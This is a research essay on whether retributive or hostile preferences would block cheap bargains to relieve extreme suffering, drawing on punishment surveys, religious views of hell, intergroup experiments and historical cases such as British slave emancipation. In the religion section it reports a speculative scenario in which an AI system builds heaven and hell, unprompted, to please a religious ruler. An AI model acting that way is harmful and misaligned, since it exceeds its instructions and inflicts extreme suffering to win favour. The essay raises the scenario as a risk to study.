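For a 2006 paper, Carlsmith let people choose which facts about a case to learn before they passed sentence. They consistently preferred information relevant to what the offender deserved over information relevant to whether he or others would offend in future.

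So people seem to want punishment at least partly for its own sake, and a promise that crime will fall wouldn't fully compensate them for giving it up. But these experiments concerned ordinary crimes and prison sentences. People who believe wrongdoers deserve punishment usually also believe it should be proportionate, and will object to twenty years for a theft that deserves two. Althaus and colleagues agree that most people want retribution only against a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and don't want it to include extreme or permanent suffering. They worry about fanaticism, which can lead people to count everyone who disagrees with them as a wrongdoer and to see no limit on what wrongdoers deserve.

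Wanting revenge can also rest on a mistake. In another study, from 2008, Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert had people play a game in which one player cheated the rest of the group. People expected to feel better if they could punish the cheat, but those who could punish him felt worse afterwards than those who couldn't, apparently because punishing him kept him on their minds. Harsanyi's test is what people would want if they knew all the facts, so it might remove some vengeful desires without his having to exclude them explicitly. It would have less effect on the desires of someone who punishes out of duty and never expected to enjoy it.

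### The blessed and the damned

Belief in deserved torment has a long history in religions with billions of followers. Althaus and colleagues quote a verse of the Quran in which God replaces the burnt skin of unbelievers so that they keep feeling the fire. They also cite two hadiths (reports of Muhammad's words) in which people bound for hell outnumber those bound for paradise by 100 to one or 1,000 to one.

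The main Christian example in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is Thomas Aquinas. In the *Summa Theologica*, the blessed in heaven see the sufferings of the damned perfectly, so that their own happiness "may be more delightful to them". The passage is in the Supplement, which followers of Aquinas compiled from his earlier work after his death. In the same discussion, Aquinas holds that the saints rejoice in the divine justice they see in the punishment and in having escaped it themselves, but not in the punishment as such. The paper's quotation omits this distinction.

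Whether the saints would object if the damned went free depends on why they rejoice. A saint who was glad only of his own escape would lose nothing, but one who rejoiced in justice would object for as long as he believed that justice required the pain. He would be as hard to bargain with as someone who simply hated the damned. Aquinas also answers the objection that no finite crime can deserve infinite punishment. He argues that sin offends against God, who is infinite, so the ordinary sense of proportion that limits a prison sentence does not limit the punishment for sin.

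Many believers hold gentler doctrines. Christian universalists think that God will eventually redeem every soul, and annihilationists think that the unredeemed cease to exist. The Catechism of the Catholic Church teaches that hell is eternal but calls separation from God its chief punishment. Sufis emphasise divine mercy. The nearest Buddhist and Hindu equivalent to hell is Naraka, where people suffer as a natural consequence of what they did, and only until they have worked off their bad karma.

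These differences resemble those between substitutes for suffering. An annihilationist already believes that the wicked should stop existing, so he has no religious reason to demand their pain. A believer who sees hell chiefly as separation might accept exile. The questions on hell did not offer "should cease to exist" or "should live apart from everyone else" alongside unbearable pain. A survey that included both options would show how many people insist on the pain.

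Even the strictest orthodox theologians leave judgment to God. Paul tells the Christians of Rome not to take revenge, because vengeance belongs to the Lord. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has recommended building a hell, and expect that most would call the idea blasphemous. Muslims and Christians who agreed that "we" should create one were therefore going against their own traditions, assuming they had considered that "we" meant people rather than God.

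But religious people do sometimes act to bring prophecies about. The Islamic State put disproportionate effort into holding Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because a hadith names it as the site of a battle at the end of the world. Althaus and colleagues worry that a fanatic with sufficiently powerful technology might see building heaven and hell as a way to make scripture true. They also imagine an AI system that builds both without instructions, to please a religious ruler whose holy books lead him to expect them. Both scenarios are speculative and require overriding a prohibition that most believers recognise at once.

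That prohibition does not apply to atheists. Most people in China are atheist or agnostic, and the Chinese sample was among those with the higher figures. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who is well known for arguing that people deserve compassion because biology shapes what they do, opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of paralysing Hitler and keeping him alive in endless pain, but insists he would never want to act on it. Someone with the same fantasy and no such scruples could easily agree with all three survey statements.

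### From agreement to a price

A bargain with people who want the wicked to suffer depends on what they would give up to get their way. Someone who would give up a year's income to keep hell in existence and someone who would give up almost nothing can both answer 7. The hostility weight α is the rate at which a person would trade other things they value for such suffering. None of the survey questions offered a trade, so the answers leave α unknown even for a respondent who was attentive, honest and consistent.

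The responses also don't show how the price grows with the number of victims. Suppose a man wants $100 to let one of the damned go. If he minds each release equally, freeing 80 million of them will cost $8 billion. But perhaps he wants to live in a world where evil is punished, and finds 80 million tormented sinners hardly more satisfying than a few thousand. He might then free all of them for $1,000. The bargaining model assumes that he minds each release equally. If most retributive people would accept the $1,000 instead, the model greatly exaggerates the cost of relieving very many victims.

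Althaus and colleagues suspect that sadists would be easier to bargain with than fanatics. They think a sadist's wishes are mostly self-centred and opportunistic, so others could probably persuade him to give them up in a trade. A fanatic's wishes are more likely to follow from a principle that applies to every heretic, however many there are. He may also see any trade as a betrayal of what he holds sacred, in which case no offer would persuade him. This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the general character of fanatical movements. Nobody has asked the people who say they would create hell what they would accept instead.

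Researchers could easily ask questions about α. They could tell respondents that the system already exists and costs each taxpayer $10 a year, then raise the figure until support collapses. They could also offer a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice in return for letting one prisoner go, and then for letting a million go. The answers would still be hypothetical.

A weak wish may still be enough to do harm. Althaus and colleagues point out that a sufficiently powerful AI could make acting on a preference about as easy as answering a survey question. They compare this with the bombing of Hiroshima, where the bomber's crew probably could not have killed the city's people by hand. If creating a hell required no sacrifice, someone who cared only slightly about punishing the wicked might do it with no more thought than respondents gave to the questionnaire.

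This is less discouraging for the cheap-compromise argument than it sounds. Someone who would create a hell only because it was free would presumably close it for a small payment, if somebody who cared about the victims offered one and he was willing to listen. People who would refuse any payment are a greater problem for the argument, and they could make up nearly all of the 11–25% or hardly any of it.

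## Experiments on group advantage and moral trade

In some experiments, unlike in the surveys on punishment, people must give something up if they want others to do badly. They choose between more for their own group and a larger lead over another group, and how much they give up for the lead is some evidence of their hostility weight.

### Dividing points between strangers

In the early 1970s the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues studied how little it takes for people to favour their own group. In one experiment, which Hornsey (2008) describes in *Social identity theory*, schoolboys in Bristol estimated how many dots were on a page. The researchers then labelled them "overestimators" or "underestimators" at random, but told them the labels were based on their answers. Each boy then divided points worth small sums of money between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers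 and groups.

A boy divided the points by picking one column from a table of numbers, or matrix. One matrix had 13 columns. The first gave 7 points to a boy in the chooser's own group and 1 to a boy in the other group. Each step to the right added one point for the first boy and two for the second, so the middle column gave them 13 each and the last gave them 19 and 25. From left to right, the joint total rises from 8 to 44, while the chooser's group goes from 6 points ahead to 6 behind. Someone who wants the most points for his own group will choose the last column, as will someone who wants the largest total. The first column appeals only to someone who wants the largest lead, since it gives his own group 12 fewer points than the last.

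In this matrix, the same column maximizes both the own group's points and the joint total, so the researchers needed other matrices to tell the two motives apart. In one of these, the columns ran from 19 points for the own group and 1 for the other group to 7 for the own group and 25 for the other. The total rises from 20 to 32 as the own group's points fall, so no column maximizes both.

Tajfel and three colleagues published the results in 1971 as *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*. In their second series of experiments, the joint total had no significant effect on how the boys divided the money. Their own group's gain did, but the difference between the groups had the clearest effect, even when a bigger difference meant less for their own side. Lemyre later counted more than 20 experiments supporting the conclusion that sorting people into groups can be enough to make them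 discriminate. But people can discriminate without wanting to be ahead of the other group. A boy who picks 19 and 1 in the second matrix may only want the most for his own side.

The first matrix is more informative about bargaining. Each step to the left takes one point from a boy's own group and two from the other group. A boy who values his group's points as he would his own would find the step worthwhile only if his hostility weight α is above 0.5. In the bargaining model, a party with a weight of 0.5 demanded a third of the gain from relief.

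### One of Vladimir's eyes

In an Eastern European folk tale, God offers a poor peasant called Vladimir anything he wants, on condition that his neighbour Ivan gets twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. If Vladimir values each eye equally, his request makes sense whenever his α is above 0.5. With an α that high, he would also have turned down a cow, because the pleasure of owning one would not make up for Ivan owning two.

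In *Vladimir's Choice and the Distribution of Social Resources*, Sidanius, Haley and colleagues (2007) gave a similar choice to 186 White undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. They asked the students to assume that the university's governing board had decided to fund ethnic student organisations, some mostly White and others mostly minority. The students chose from seven ways of dividing the money, which match every second column of Tajfel's first matrix. The table shows the choices of the 176 students who answered.

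| White organisations ($ million) | Minority organisations ($ million) | White lead ($ million) | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 11.4% |
| 17 | 21 | −4 | 6.8% |
| 15 | 17 | −2 | 10.2% |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 55.7% |
| 11 | 9 | 2 | 6.8% |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 4.5% |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 4.5% |

About 16% accepted millions of dollars less for White organisations in order to put them ahead. More than half chose equal amounts, although this also left White organisations with $6 million less than they could have had.

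A fixed hostility weight can't explain the popularity of the middle option, because it predicts that people will choose the extreme of 7 and 1 if their weight is above 0.5 and the extreme of 19 and 25 if it is below. Equal shares make sense for someone who mainly dislikes being behind, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, or for someone who feels no ill will and thinks a university should treat ethnic groups equally. Neither kind of person would object to relieving victims who are far worse off than they are.

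Sidanius and colleagues measured students' social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups, using a 16-item questionnaire with statements such as "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups". Its correlation with choosing a White lead was 0.31. Students who thought that minorities could advance only at White people's expense also favoured the lead more, with a correlation of 0.23. Both relationships remained after the researchers controlled for gender and economic conservatism. How strongly students identified with their ethnic group made no significant difference, so loyalty to one's own group may be a poor guide to whether someone will pay to disadvantage another.

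A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the students' choices, and their average social dominance score was low, at 2.27 on a scale from 1 to 7. If people who like hierarchy are more likely to lead a bargaining party, its demands could be harsher than those of its average member. But the students were spending imaginary money, and nobody told them how much there was. Some may have picked a small allocation because they wanted the university to spend the rest on teaching.

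### Gains for America and its trading partners

Voters think similarly about foreign trade. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim asked Americans to judge trade policies, and varied whether Americans and people in the partner country would gain or lose. Respondents cared more about gains to Americans than about total gains, especially if they thought Americans more deserving. This preference alone would not obstruct a bargain.

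But some respondents, who saw the two countries as competitors, preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both. They may have wanted to be ahead for its own sake, feared that the partner would use its gains against American firms, or doubted that both countries could win. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right, or how much American prosperity they would have given up to make the partner worse off.

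### When harm is optional

Much of what looks like hostility between groups may be loyalty. A soldier who fires at the enemy may want only to protect his friends. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv designed a game to separate the two motives and published it in 2008 in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation in intergroup conflict*.

The payoffs below are in euros, as in a later version of the game. Two groups of three people compete. Each player can keep €40 or put it in a pool that pays her and her two teammates €20 each. Contributing therefore costs her €20 and makes her group €20 better off overall. In the older form of the game, her contribution also takes €20 from each of the three opponents, so she can't help her team without harming the other. Halevy and colleagues added a second pool that gives her team the same benefit without affecting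 the opponents.

When players could help their own group only by harming the other, the contribution rate to the harmful pool was about 30%. It fell to about 6% when the harmless pool was also available. Harm cost no more than restraint, so in the linear model even a player with a hostility weight of 0.01 should have chosen it. So most players either felt no ill will towards the other group or didn't think it right to act on it. In a later experiment with repeated rounds, harm remained rare even between groups that had only the harmful pool in the early rounds.

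These players were strangers in groups that existed only for the experiment. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, repeated the game with 395 German football fans. Some faced fans of their club's historic enemy, such as Schalke for Dortmund supporters, while others faced fans of a club with no special rivalry or of their own club. When both pools were available, 23% chose to harm the other group, 56% helped their own group without harming the other, and the rest kept their money. Fans were no more likely to choose harm when facing fans of the historic enemy than when facing fans of their own club.

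Weisel and Böhm also designed a version in which players could help their opponents. One pool gave €20 to each teammate, including the contributor, and nothing to the opponents, while the other gave €20 to all six players. Helping the opponents cost contributors nothing extra, yet 60% of fans facing their historic enemies chose the pool that gave those opponents nothing.

Weisel and Böhm found the same thing in politics when they ran the games with 1,550 students who supported one of four mainstream German parties. Some faced supporters of the far-right National Democratic Party, whom the students regarded as morally opposed to them. Of those who contributed, about half chose to harm the far-right group when they could have left it alone, and 85% withheld help that would have cost them nothing. Rivalry between the mainstream parties led to less hostility. It made students more likely to withhold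 help, but not more likely to choose harm.

This distinction between harming and not helping matters for agreements about suffering. A party that runs a prison camp may feel that keeping it open harms the prisoners, while a party that had no part in setting it up may see a vote against closing it as merely declining to help. The experiments suggest that the second party will find it easier to act on its dislike of the prisoners, which is a problem if closing the camp needs everyone's consent. Weisel and Böhm suggest that stressing how similar the consequences are might make people less willing to withhold help, but they didn't test this.

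### Trading with the other party

None of these experiments let the two sides negotiate. Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft from 2025, asked 2,244 Americans about a deal much like the one Ord imagined between opponents over gun control. Respondents imagined that they were about to give $100 to a cause on their side of politics and that someone else was about to give $100 to the other side. In this scenario, a friend suggested that both instead give the money to a charity the respondent liked, such as a children's hospital. When the causes were Democratic and Republican, 86% would have agreed, compared with 73% when the causes were for and against abortion rights.

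Those figures surprised Pelc, so he ran a second experiment under less favourable conditions. He surveyed 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days before the 2024 presidential election and replaced the hospital with the conservation of public parks, which few people feel strongly about. Even so, 83% accepted.

In the first survey, he also asked everyone for the main reason they might hesitate.

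| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the bargain | 27% | 23% |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side's organisations use money more effectively | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Pelc concludes that practical worries matter more than moral ones. This is clear for party donations. But for abortion, the two moral objections together account for 29% of answers, more than distrust of Taylor does, so a guarantee that both sides would pay might not satisfy many of the doubters. Pelc expected respondents to become more willing to make the deal after reading that members of Congress routinely swap support for each other's bills, but they became less willing. The drop was concentrated among people who judge actions by duty more than by results.

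The second experiment varied how committed the opponent was. Among respondents who described themselves as strong partisans, 78% accepted the deal, compared with 88% of moderates. Whether the opponent was moderate or strongly committed made little difference. Pelc had expected a committed opponent to make the deal more valuable, and suggests that dislike of such people may have cancelled out the added value. But there may have been no added value to cancel, because in his formula a Democrat minds a dollar going to the Republicans exactly as much as she values a dollar going to her own party. Two $100 donations therefore offset each other, and the deal is worth whatever she thinks $200 for parks is worth, however committed either side is. Stronger commitment only makes cheating more tempting, since a donor who cares more about her party than about parks would like to break her promise while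 the other side keeps its own. This would help explain why people with strong views were especially worried about trust.

These results are encouraging for bargains in which opponents stop wasting resources on each other. They are weaker evidence about hostility, because nobody had to help an opponent. The money went to sick children or public parks, and Taylor got nothing except the satisfaction of making the deal. The list of concerns also didn't include disliking Taylor's side. If 83% still agreed when the $200 would go towards medical bills for supporters of the other party, that would be strong evidence that partisan dislike doesn't prevent cheap agreements to relieve suffering.

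Pelc picked the charities by looking for issues on which Americans' opinions were least related to their party. He warns that such issues become scarcer as politics polarises, because more questions become tests of which side a person is on. Concern for digital minds could also become partisan if one party took it up and the other came to mock it.

Making a deal did not clearly soften respondents' feelings towards the other party. In the second experiment, half the respondents answered questions about the other party after hearing that their opponent had accepted the deal, and half answered them beforehand. The questions included whether some of the other party's points were valid and whether they would like to do a paid online task with someone like their opponent. Those who had heard about the deal were slightly friendlier, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Moral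 Trade Under Polarization*, an undated conference abstract about the same two experiments, Pelc writes that moral trade may reduce polarisation by making people more tolerant, but he gives no figures, so the result in the draft is the better guide for now.

A real exchange might have a stronger effect than an imaginary one. In 2012 a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, planned a website called RePledge, where supporters of rival presidential candidates could redirect their donations in this way. The Federal Election Commission approved it, but he could not raise the money to launch it.

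### From euros to agony

Small stakes make it cheap to be spiteful. Weisel and Böhm paid only six of the 395 football fans, so the €40 was worth about 61 cents on average. A Dortmund fan who keeps €20 from a Schalke fan may be carrying on a joke they both enjoy, and he might well give the same man first aid after a car crash.

When a person loses nothing by refusing to help, the refusal also shows only that their hostility weight is above zero, not whether it is 0.001 or 2. Even a very small weight could be a problem for a bargain about s-risks, since at 0.001 a party would still want about 1,000 units in return for relief worth a million. But this assumes that the party gives the same weight to its rivals' relief from agony as to a few euros for a rival football fan. It might instead mildly resent its rivals when they are comfortable and pity them when they are in agony. An estimate scaled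 up from small sums would then have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

Some evidence suggests that people share out bad things differently from good ones. In experiments from 1992, Amélie Mummendey and her colleagues had people divide up seconds of unpleasant noise instead of money, and found that merely belonging to different groups was no longer enough to make them discriminate. But a few seconds of noise are much milder than torture, so the finding may not apply to extreme suffering.

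Payoffs in money can also make people look kinder than they would be in a serious conflict. The students who faced far-right voters hadn't lost relatives to them, and German politics is fairly mild. People emerging from a civil war might give up a lot to make their enemies suffer, and it's hard to estimate how much from experiments that used a football rivalry or a list of student organisations.

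In a 2010 study by Grit Hein and four colleagues, male football fans in Switzerland watched other men receive painful electric shocks and could reduce a man's pain by taking some of it themselves. They did this more often for fans of their own team than for fans of a rival. Refusing to take a shock for a rival isn't hostile, since most people wouldn't take one for a stranger. But those with the lowest opinion of the rival fans helped them least, and showed more activity in a part of the brain associated with reward while watching them in pain. With only 16 participants, the study is too small to show how common that reaction is. It also didn't offer the fans payment for letting a rival's pain stop, as a bargain would.

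## Historical cases among states and social ranks

The experiments used small sums and groups with little to fight over. Governments and ruling classes have faced similar choices with far more at stake, but they usually had several motives at once, and nobody could rerun events to separate them. A useful test for each case below is whether a party that cared only about its own wealth and safety would have acted the same way.

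### Trade rules between allies

The Tokyo Round, a series of world trade negotiations that ended in 1979, cut tariffs and produced codes on other obstacles to trade. According to the World Bank, one code aimed to stop countries from using technical standards to impede imports, and another set up a uniform way of valuing goods at customs. Some codes worked better than others. In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco used their record from 1980 to 1987 to test two theories of why states that share an interest still fail to cooperate.

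Liberal institutionalism holds that each state wants the most for itself and mainly fears that its partners will cheat. Realism holds that states are "defensive positionalists" that worry about a partner gaining more than they do. If a code is easy to enforce and benefits everyone, but unequally, institutionalists would expect states to sign it and keep to it. On Grieco's view, the state that gains less may hold back. He had argued for realism on theoretical grounds in his 1988 article *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, and he concluded that it also better explained how the codes fared. The leading traders were mostly military allies, so if relative gains mattered even to them, they would presumably matter more between enemies.

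The same behaviour can have a simpler explanation. Suppose a code required European telephone companies to consider American suppliers, and American firms would win far more orders from it than European firms would. A European government might refuse because America gains more, or because its own manufacturers would lose business and lobby hard while telephone users would barely notice the savings. Both theories predict a refusal, since most of the orders American firms gained would be orders European manufacturers lost. A government may also complain about unequal gains simply to get better terms.

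In *Game Modelling the Tokyo Round of Tariff Negotiations*, Baldwin and Clarke treat the talks as a game in which the United States and the European Community each tried to minimise its own welfare losses, with no objection to the other side's gains. They found that the model may closely track what the negotiators decided, so self-interest alone may explain much of the outcome. But the model covers tariffs, which are easier to measure than technical standards, so it doesn't refute Grieco's account of the codes.

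A better test would be a code that cost no domestic industry anything but benefited the partner more. If governments rejected it, losses to their own producers couldn't be the reason, though fear of what the partner might do with its gains still could be. Governments did agree to the Tokyo codes, so any concern they had about relative gains was too weak to prevent a deal.

### Honour and the slave owner

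The sociologist Orlando Patterson argued that slave owners gained honour from their slaves as well as work. His *Slavery and social death* (1982) defines slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". Natal alienation means that slaves have no recognised claim to their own parents, children or ancestors. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Slavery and Social Death*, Patterson held that the slave has no honour and that all of it goes to the master. He therefore saw no hypocrisy in American slaveholders who prized honour and freedom. First Things' *Un-Peculiar Institution* quotes his remark that those who dishonour others are best placed to appreciate "what joy it is to possess what they deny".

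If Patterson is right, an owner who frees his slaves loses some of his standing as well as their labour. Compensation that covered only the wages of hired replacements would therefore leave him worse off. Patterson's best evidence comes from societies where slaves earned their owners little. The Tupinambá of Brazil, for example, kept war captives mainly as proof of the captor's honour and eventually killed them, so a cheaper source of labour would have been no substitute.

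Most slavery in the Americas was a business, however, and economists have a strong objection to treating honour as a major motive for it. In 1958 Alfred Conrad and John Meyer estimated that slaves in the American South had earned their owners about as much as other investments would have. If buyers had also been paying for honour, we would expect them to have bid prices up until slaves earned less than other investments. Planters also moved slaves to wherever crops paid best, as an owner interested only in profit would.

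That evidence sets an upper bound on what the typical buyer would have paid for the honour of owning one more slave, but not on what a planter with two hundred slaves would have demanded to give them all up. He might have valued his position far above its market price. The evidence also doesn't cover the standing that free people got from slavery without buying anyone. Historians still dispute how well Patterson's account fits different societies. *On Human Bondage*, edited by Bodel and Scheidel, collects essays on cases from ancient Rome to modern Brazil, with a reply from Patterson.

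People of high rank could also keep their honour after the worst cruelty ended. A master who lost the right to whip his servants might keep most of his standing if they still had to step aside for him in the street.

### Du Bois and the white worker

After slavery ended in the United States, poor white workers in the South had good economic reasons to side with Black workers against their employers. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), the sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois asked why so few did. He answered, in a passage quoted in *Du Bois and the Wages of Whiteness*, that white labourers received low pay but also "a sort of public and psychological wage". They received deference and courtesy titles because they were white, and they could attend public functions with white people of every class. A white man on very low pay still had somebody below him, which would matter a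 great deal to anyone with the last-place aversion that Kuziemko and her colleagues studied.

Some of this "wage" was material. Du Bois also mentioned better schools and lenient courts, which a family might want without caring about anyone's rank. White workers also had a financial motive to keep Black workers out of a trade, since doing so left fewer competitors for jobs and made strikers harder to replace. In the economist Gary Becker's 1957 model, white employers lose from discrimination but white workers can gain, so on that account the workers were protecting their ordinary pay.

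Du Bois himself gave economic competition a large role. He thought a "carefully planned and slowly evolved method" had divided white and Black workers, which suggests that racial hatred partly resulted from other people's efforts to keep labour cheap. If so, white workers may never have faced a clear choice between higher pay and higher rank, and we can't infer how much pay they would have given up for rank. His account also covers a whole region over several decades, during which many things changed at once.

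If the psychological wage was real, winning over white workers would have been expensive. Black people's deference to them cost employers almost nothing, but a reformer who wanted to end it would have had to offer white workers something else in its place, probably money.

### Jackson closes its pools

In 1962 Jackson, Mississippi, ran five swimming pools, four for white residents and one for Black residents. That year a federal court ruled that the city couldn't enforce segregation in its recreational facilities. After the appeals ended, Jackson opened its parks, auditoriums, golf courses and zoo to everyone, but the pools, which it had closed in 1963, stayed closed. Black residents sued to reopen them, and the US Supreme Court ruled against them five to four in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971).

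White residents gave up pools they used. The city charged 10 or 20 cents a swim, and two of the white pools each took in about $8,000 a year. If all of that came from admissions, each pool sold at least 40,000 swims a year. Each cost about $10,000 a year to run, so closing them saved the city at most about $2,000 a pool each year, and less in practice because the city kept both empty pools in good repair.

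Jackson officials swore that integrated pools would be neither safe nor economical, and a majority of the justices thought there was substantial evidence for this. Justice Byron White, dissenting, said that the only evidence was the officials' own opinion, and pointed out that earlier desegregation of recreational facilities in Memphis had been peaceful. Some pools elsewhere did close for commercial reasons. An article from the University at Buffalo (2019) describes pools, bowling alleys and skating rinks shutting as their white customers left for the suburbs, and an owner with no racial feelings might close a business that had lost its customers. But Jackson closed its pools before anyone could find out whether the swimmers would leave. Even if the officials were right, they were predicting that many white residents would rather give up a cheap swim than share a pool.

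The white leaders don't seem to have objected to Black people swimming, although closing the pools looks like Vladimir giving up an eye. In May 1963, days before the pools failed to open for the summer, Mayor Allen Thompson was still talking about a proposed $100,000 pool for Black residents, which he said couldn't go ahead while there was a "threat of racial disturbances". A year earlier he had told a newspaper that "we are not going to have any intermingling". Perhaps he never meant to build the new pool. If he did, the city would have spent a good deal for Black residents to enjoy themselves separately, but refused to let them do so as equals in the same place. Concern for status, together with disgust at physical contact, describes that preference well, whereas a hostility weight doesn't.

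The closure may also have been a threat. Judge John Minor Wisdom, who dissented in the Court of Appeals, observed that Black residents now knew they could lose even their segregated facilities if they protested. A city could have closed its pools solely to discourage more lawsuits, as a firm might close one shop to frighten workers at its others out of joining a union.

The people who decided to close the pools probably didn't lose the most. The YMCA took back the pool it had leased to the city and ran it for white swimmers, and Justice William Douglas thought the closures probably hurt the poor more than the rich. A councillor whose children could swim elsewhere gave up little, but a poor white family might lose its only pool without being asked whether it minded sharing. *Desegregation of City Parks and the Civil Rights Movement* describes how officials in Montgomery, Alabama, closed every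 park for seven years and contracted with the YMCA to run segregated recreation. White residents had a substitute, so they lost less than the closures suggest.

### Twenty million pounds for the owners

In 1833 the British Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire and set aside £20 million to compensate the owners. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, describe this as a shocking sum for a Parliament preoccupied with thrift. The compensation was about 40% of annual government spending, and officials expected to need a 4% rise in all taxes for ten years to pay it off. Kaufmann and Pape put the national debt at £800 million, or 225% of national income, which implies that the compensation was between 5% and 6% of annual national income.

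The compensation came to about £25 for each of the roughly 800,000 people freed, and all of it went to their former owners. Most of those freed had to keep working for these owners without pay, as "apprentices", until 1838.

This looks like the kind of bargain the cheap-compromise argument describes, with a third party buying relief for victims who have nothing to pay with, but the owners were in a weak position. The election of 1832 had given religious reformers enough influence over the new government to insist on emancipation, and Parliament could have freed the slaves without paying. The owners got less than half of what the slaves would have fetched on the market, plus the years of unpaid labour. They resemble Tomasik's Farmer Joe, who settles for a couple of shirts because he expects to lose. We can't infer from what they accepted what they would have demanded if they could have refused,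 or how much they valued honour, since somebody who expects to lose both his workers and his standing may take whatever he can get.

Compensation was a small part of what Britain gave up. Parliament had banned the British slave trade in 1807, and for the next sixty years Britain tried to suppress other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape estimate the average annual cost of the whole effort from 1808 to 1867.

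| Cost to Britain | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05% |
| Compensation to owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for consumers | 0.24% |

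The table gives the total as 1.78% of national income, but its rows add up to 1.95%. The difference is exactly the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with supplies to slave traders. Either total is more than seven times the 0.23% of national income that rich countries spent on untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. Most of the total is an estimate of the business Britain lost. The true loss depends on how much the ships and capital that left the slave trade could earn elsewhere. The direct payments are more certain, but compensation and suppression together average only 0.14%. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mostly of disease.

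Britain's costs came mostly from lost trade and higher sugar prices, and would have been lower if its competitors had stopped using slaves at the same time. Compensation was only about a twentieth of the total, so the owners' demands were not the main reason relief was expensive. The cheap-compromise argument's second premise, that doing without the suffering costs little, was false here for a country that acted alone.

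Britain also accepted a large relative loss. Its colonies' share of the world's sugar fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850, as rivals who still imported slaves expanded. A state that refused any deal from which others gained more would never have begun suppressing the slave trade. Britain continued even though its patrols led to disputes with France and the United States. It may have been able to do so because it had the strongest navy in the world.

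The historian Eric Williams gave a material explanation for abolition, arguing that Caribbean slavery was already in decline and that ending it suited British capitalism. The New York Review of Books notes that this challenged John Stuart Mill's claim that moral conviction can sometimes override material interest. Kaufmann and Pape call Williams's thesis discredited. Sugar output reached a record in 1805, two years before Parliament banned the slave trade, and Britain's share was rising. Some supporters of abolition expected to lose money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 while saying that they would lose exports to Africa. Votes in Parliament are further evidence against Williams's explanation. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied votes on ending the naval patrols and found that ideology best explained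 how members voted.

But moral conviction can come from motives other than compassion. Kaufmann and Pape think the core supporters of abolition, Protestants outside the established Church, were fighting corruption at home and feared that God would punish England for slavery. They were never a majority, and succeeded because the main parties were so evenly balanced that each needed their votes. A future party that cared about suffering might also need the luck of holding the deciding votes.

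The public's willingness to pay had a limit too. From 1835 to 1846, duties that protected sugar grown by free workers cost British consumers at least £5 million a year, or more than £55 million over the eleven years. That was nearly three times what the owners received. Parliament then equalised the duties, which let in cheaper sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil. But it kept the patrols, and in 1850 it voted down a motion to withdraw them.

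### The cases that leave records

Somebody found every case here worth writing about. Kaufmann and Pape chose British abolition because it was the most expensive moral effort by a state that they could find, and they know of no other that clearly meets their definition. The case shows that a country can pay a great deal to end other people's suffering, but it is almost no evidence of how often countries will do so.

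Selection works in the other direction for the pools, because closures are better documented than openings. Jackson's closure of its pools led to a Supreme Court case, while the opening of its golf courses and zoo to everyone gave historians much less to discuss. Baltimore desegregated its pools, which National Geographic's *Public swimming pools are still haunted by segregation's legacy* mentions in a photograph caption. *More Sensitive Than Schools* (Wiltse 2007) recounts that courts forced many cities in the North to open their pools to Black swimmers. Those cities hadn't agreed to do so in return for a payment, but not all of them closed their pools to avoid it.

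The effect on any estimate could be large. Suppose historians record every city that closed its pools but only one in ten of those that quietly desegregated them. If their books described equal numbers of both, ten cities would have desegregated their pools for every one that closed them. A fairer count would start with every city under a court order to desegregate and find out what each one did, though it would still miss cities that desegregated their pools without a lawsuit.

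Quiet refusals can also go unrecorded. Kaufmann and Pape note that before the early 1780s no significant group in Britain pressed for action against slavery overseas, though most people there had long thought it immoral. For most of that time nobody asked slave owners what they would accept to give up slavery, so there was no failed bargain to record.

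## How competition selects for hostile preferences in evolution and AI training

Slave owners, voters and football fans got their preferences from evolution and upbringing. Some parties to a bargain over the long-term future may be AI systems, which get their preferences from training. Both evolution and training favour whatever does well in some contest, and hurting a rival can be a way to do well.

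### When harming a rival pays

The biologist W. D. Hamilton used "spite" for harming oneself in order to harm another individual more. His rule says that natural selection favours a social act if

*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *c* is the cost to the actor and *b* the benefit to the other individual, both counted in offspring, and *r* is how closely related the two are. A spiteful act has a negative *b*, so it can satisfy the rule only if *r* is negative as well. That sounds impossible, but *r* compares the other individual with an average member of the population, and someone who shares fewer of the actor's genes than average has a negative *r*. In a small population this is true of most others, because the average includes the actor. With *n* members, the actor's relatedness to a random other member is −1/(*n* − 1), which is −1 when there are two of them and −0.1 when there are eleven.

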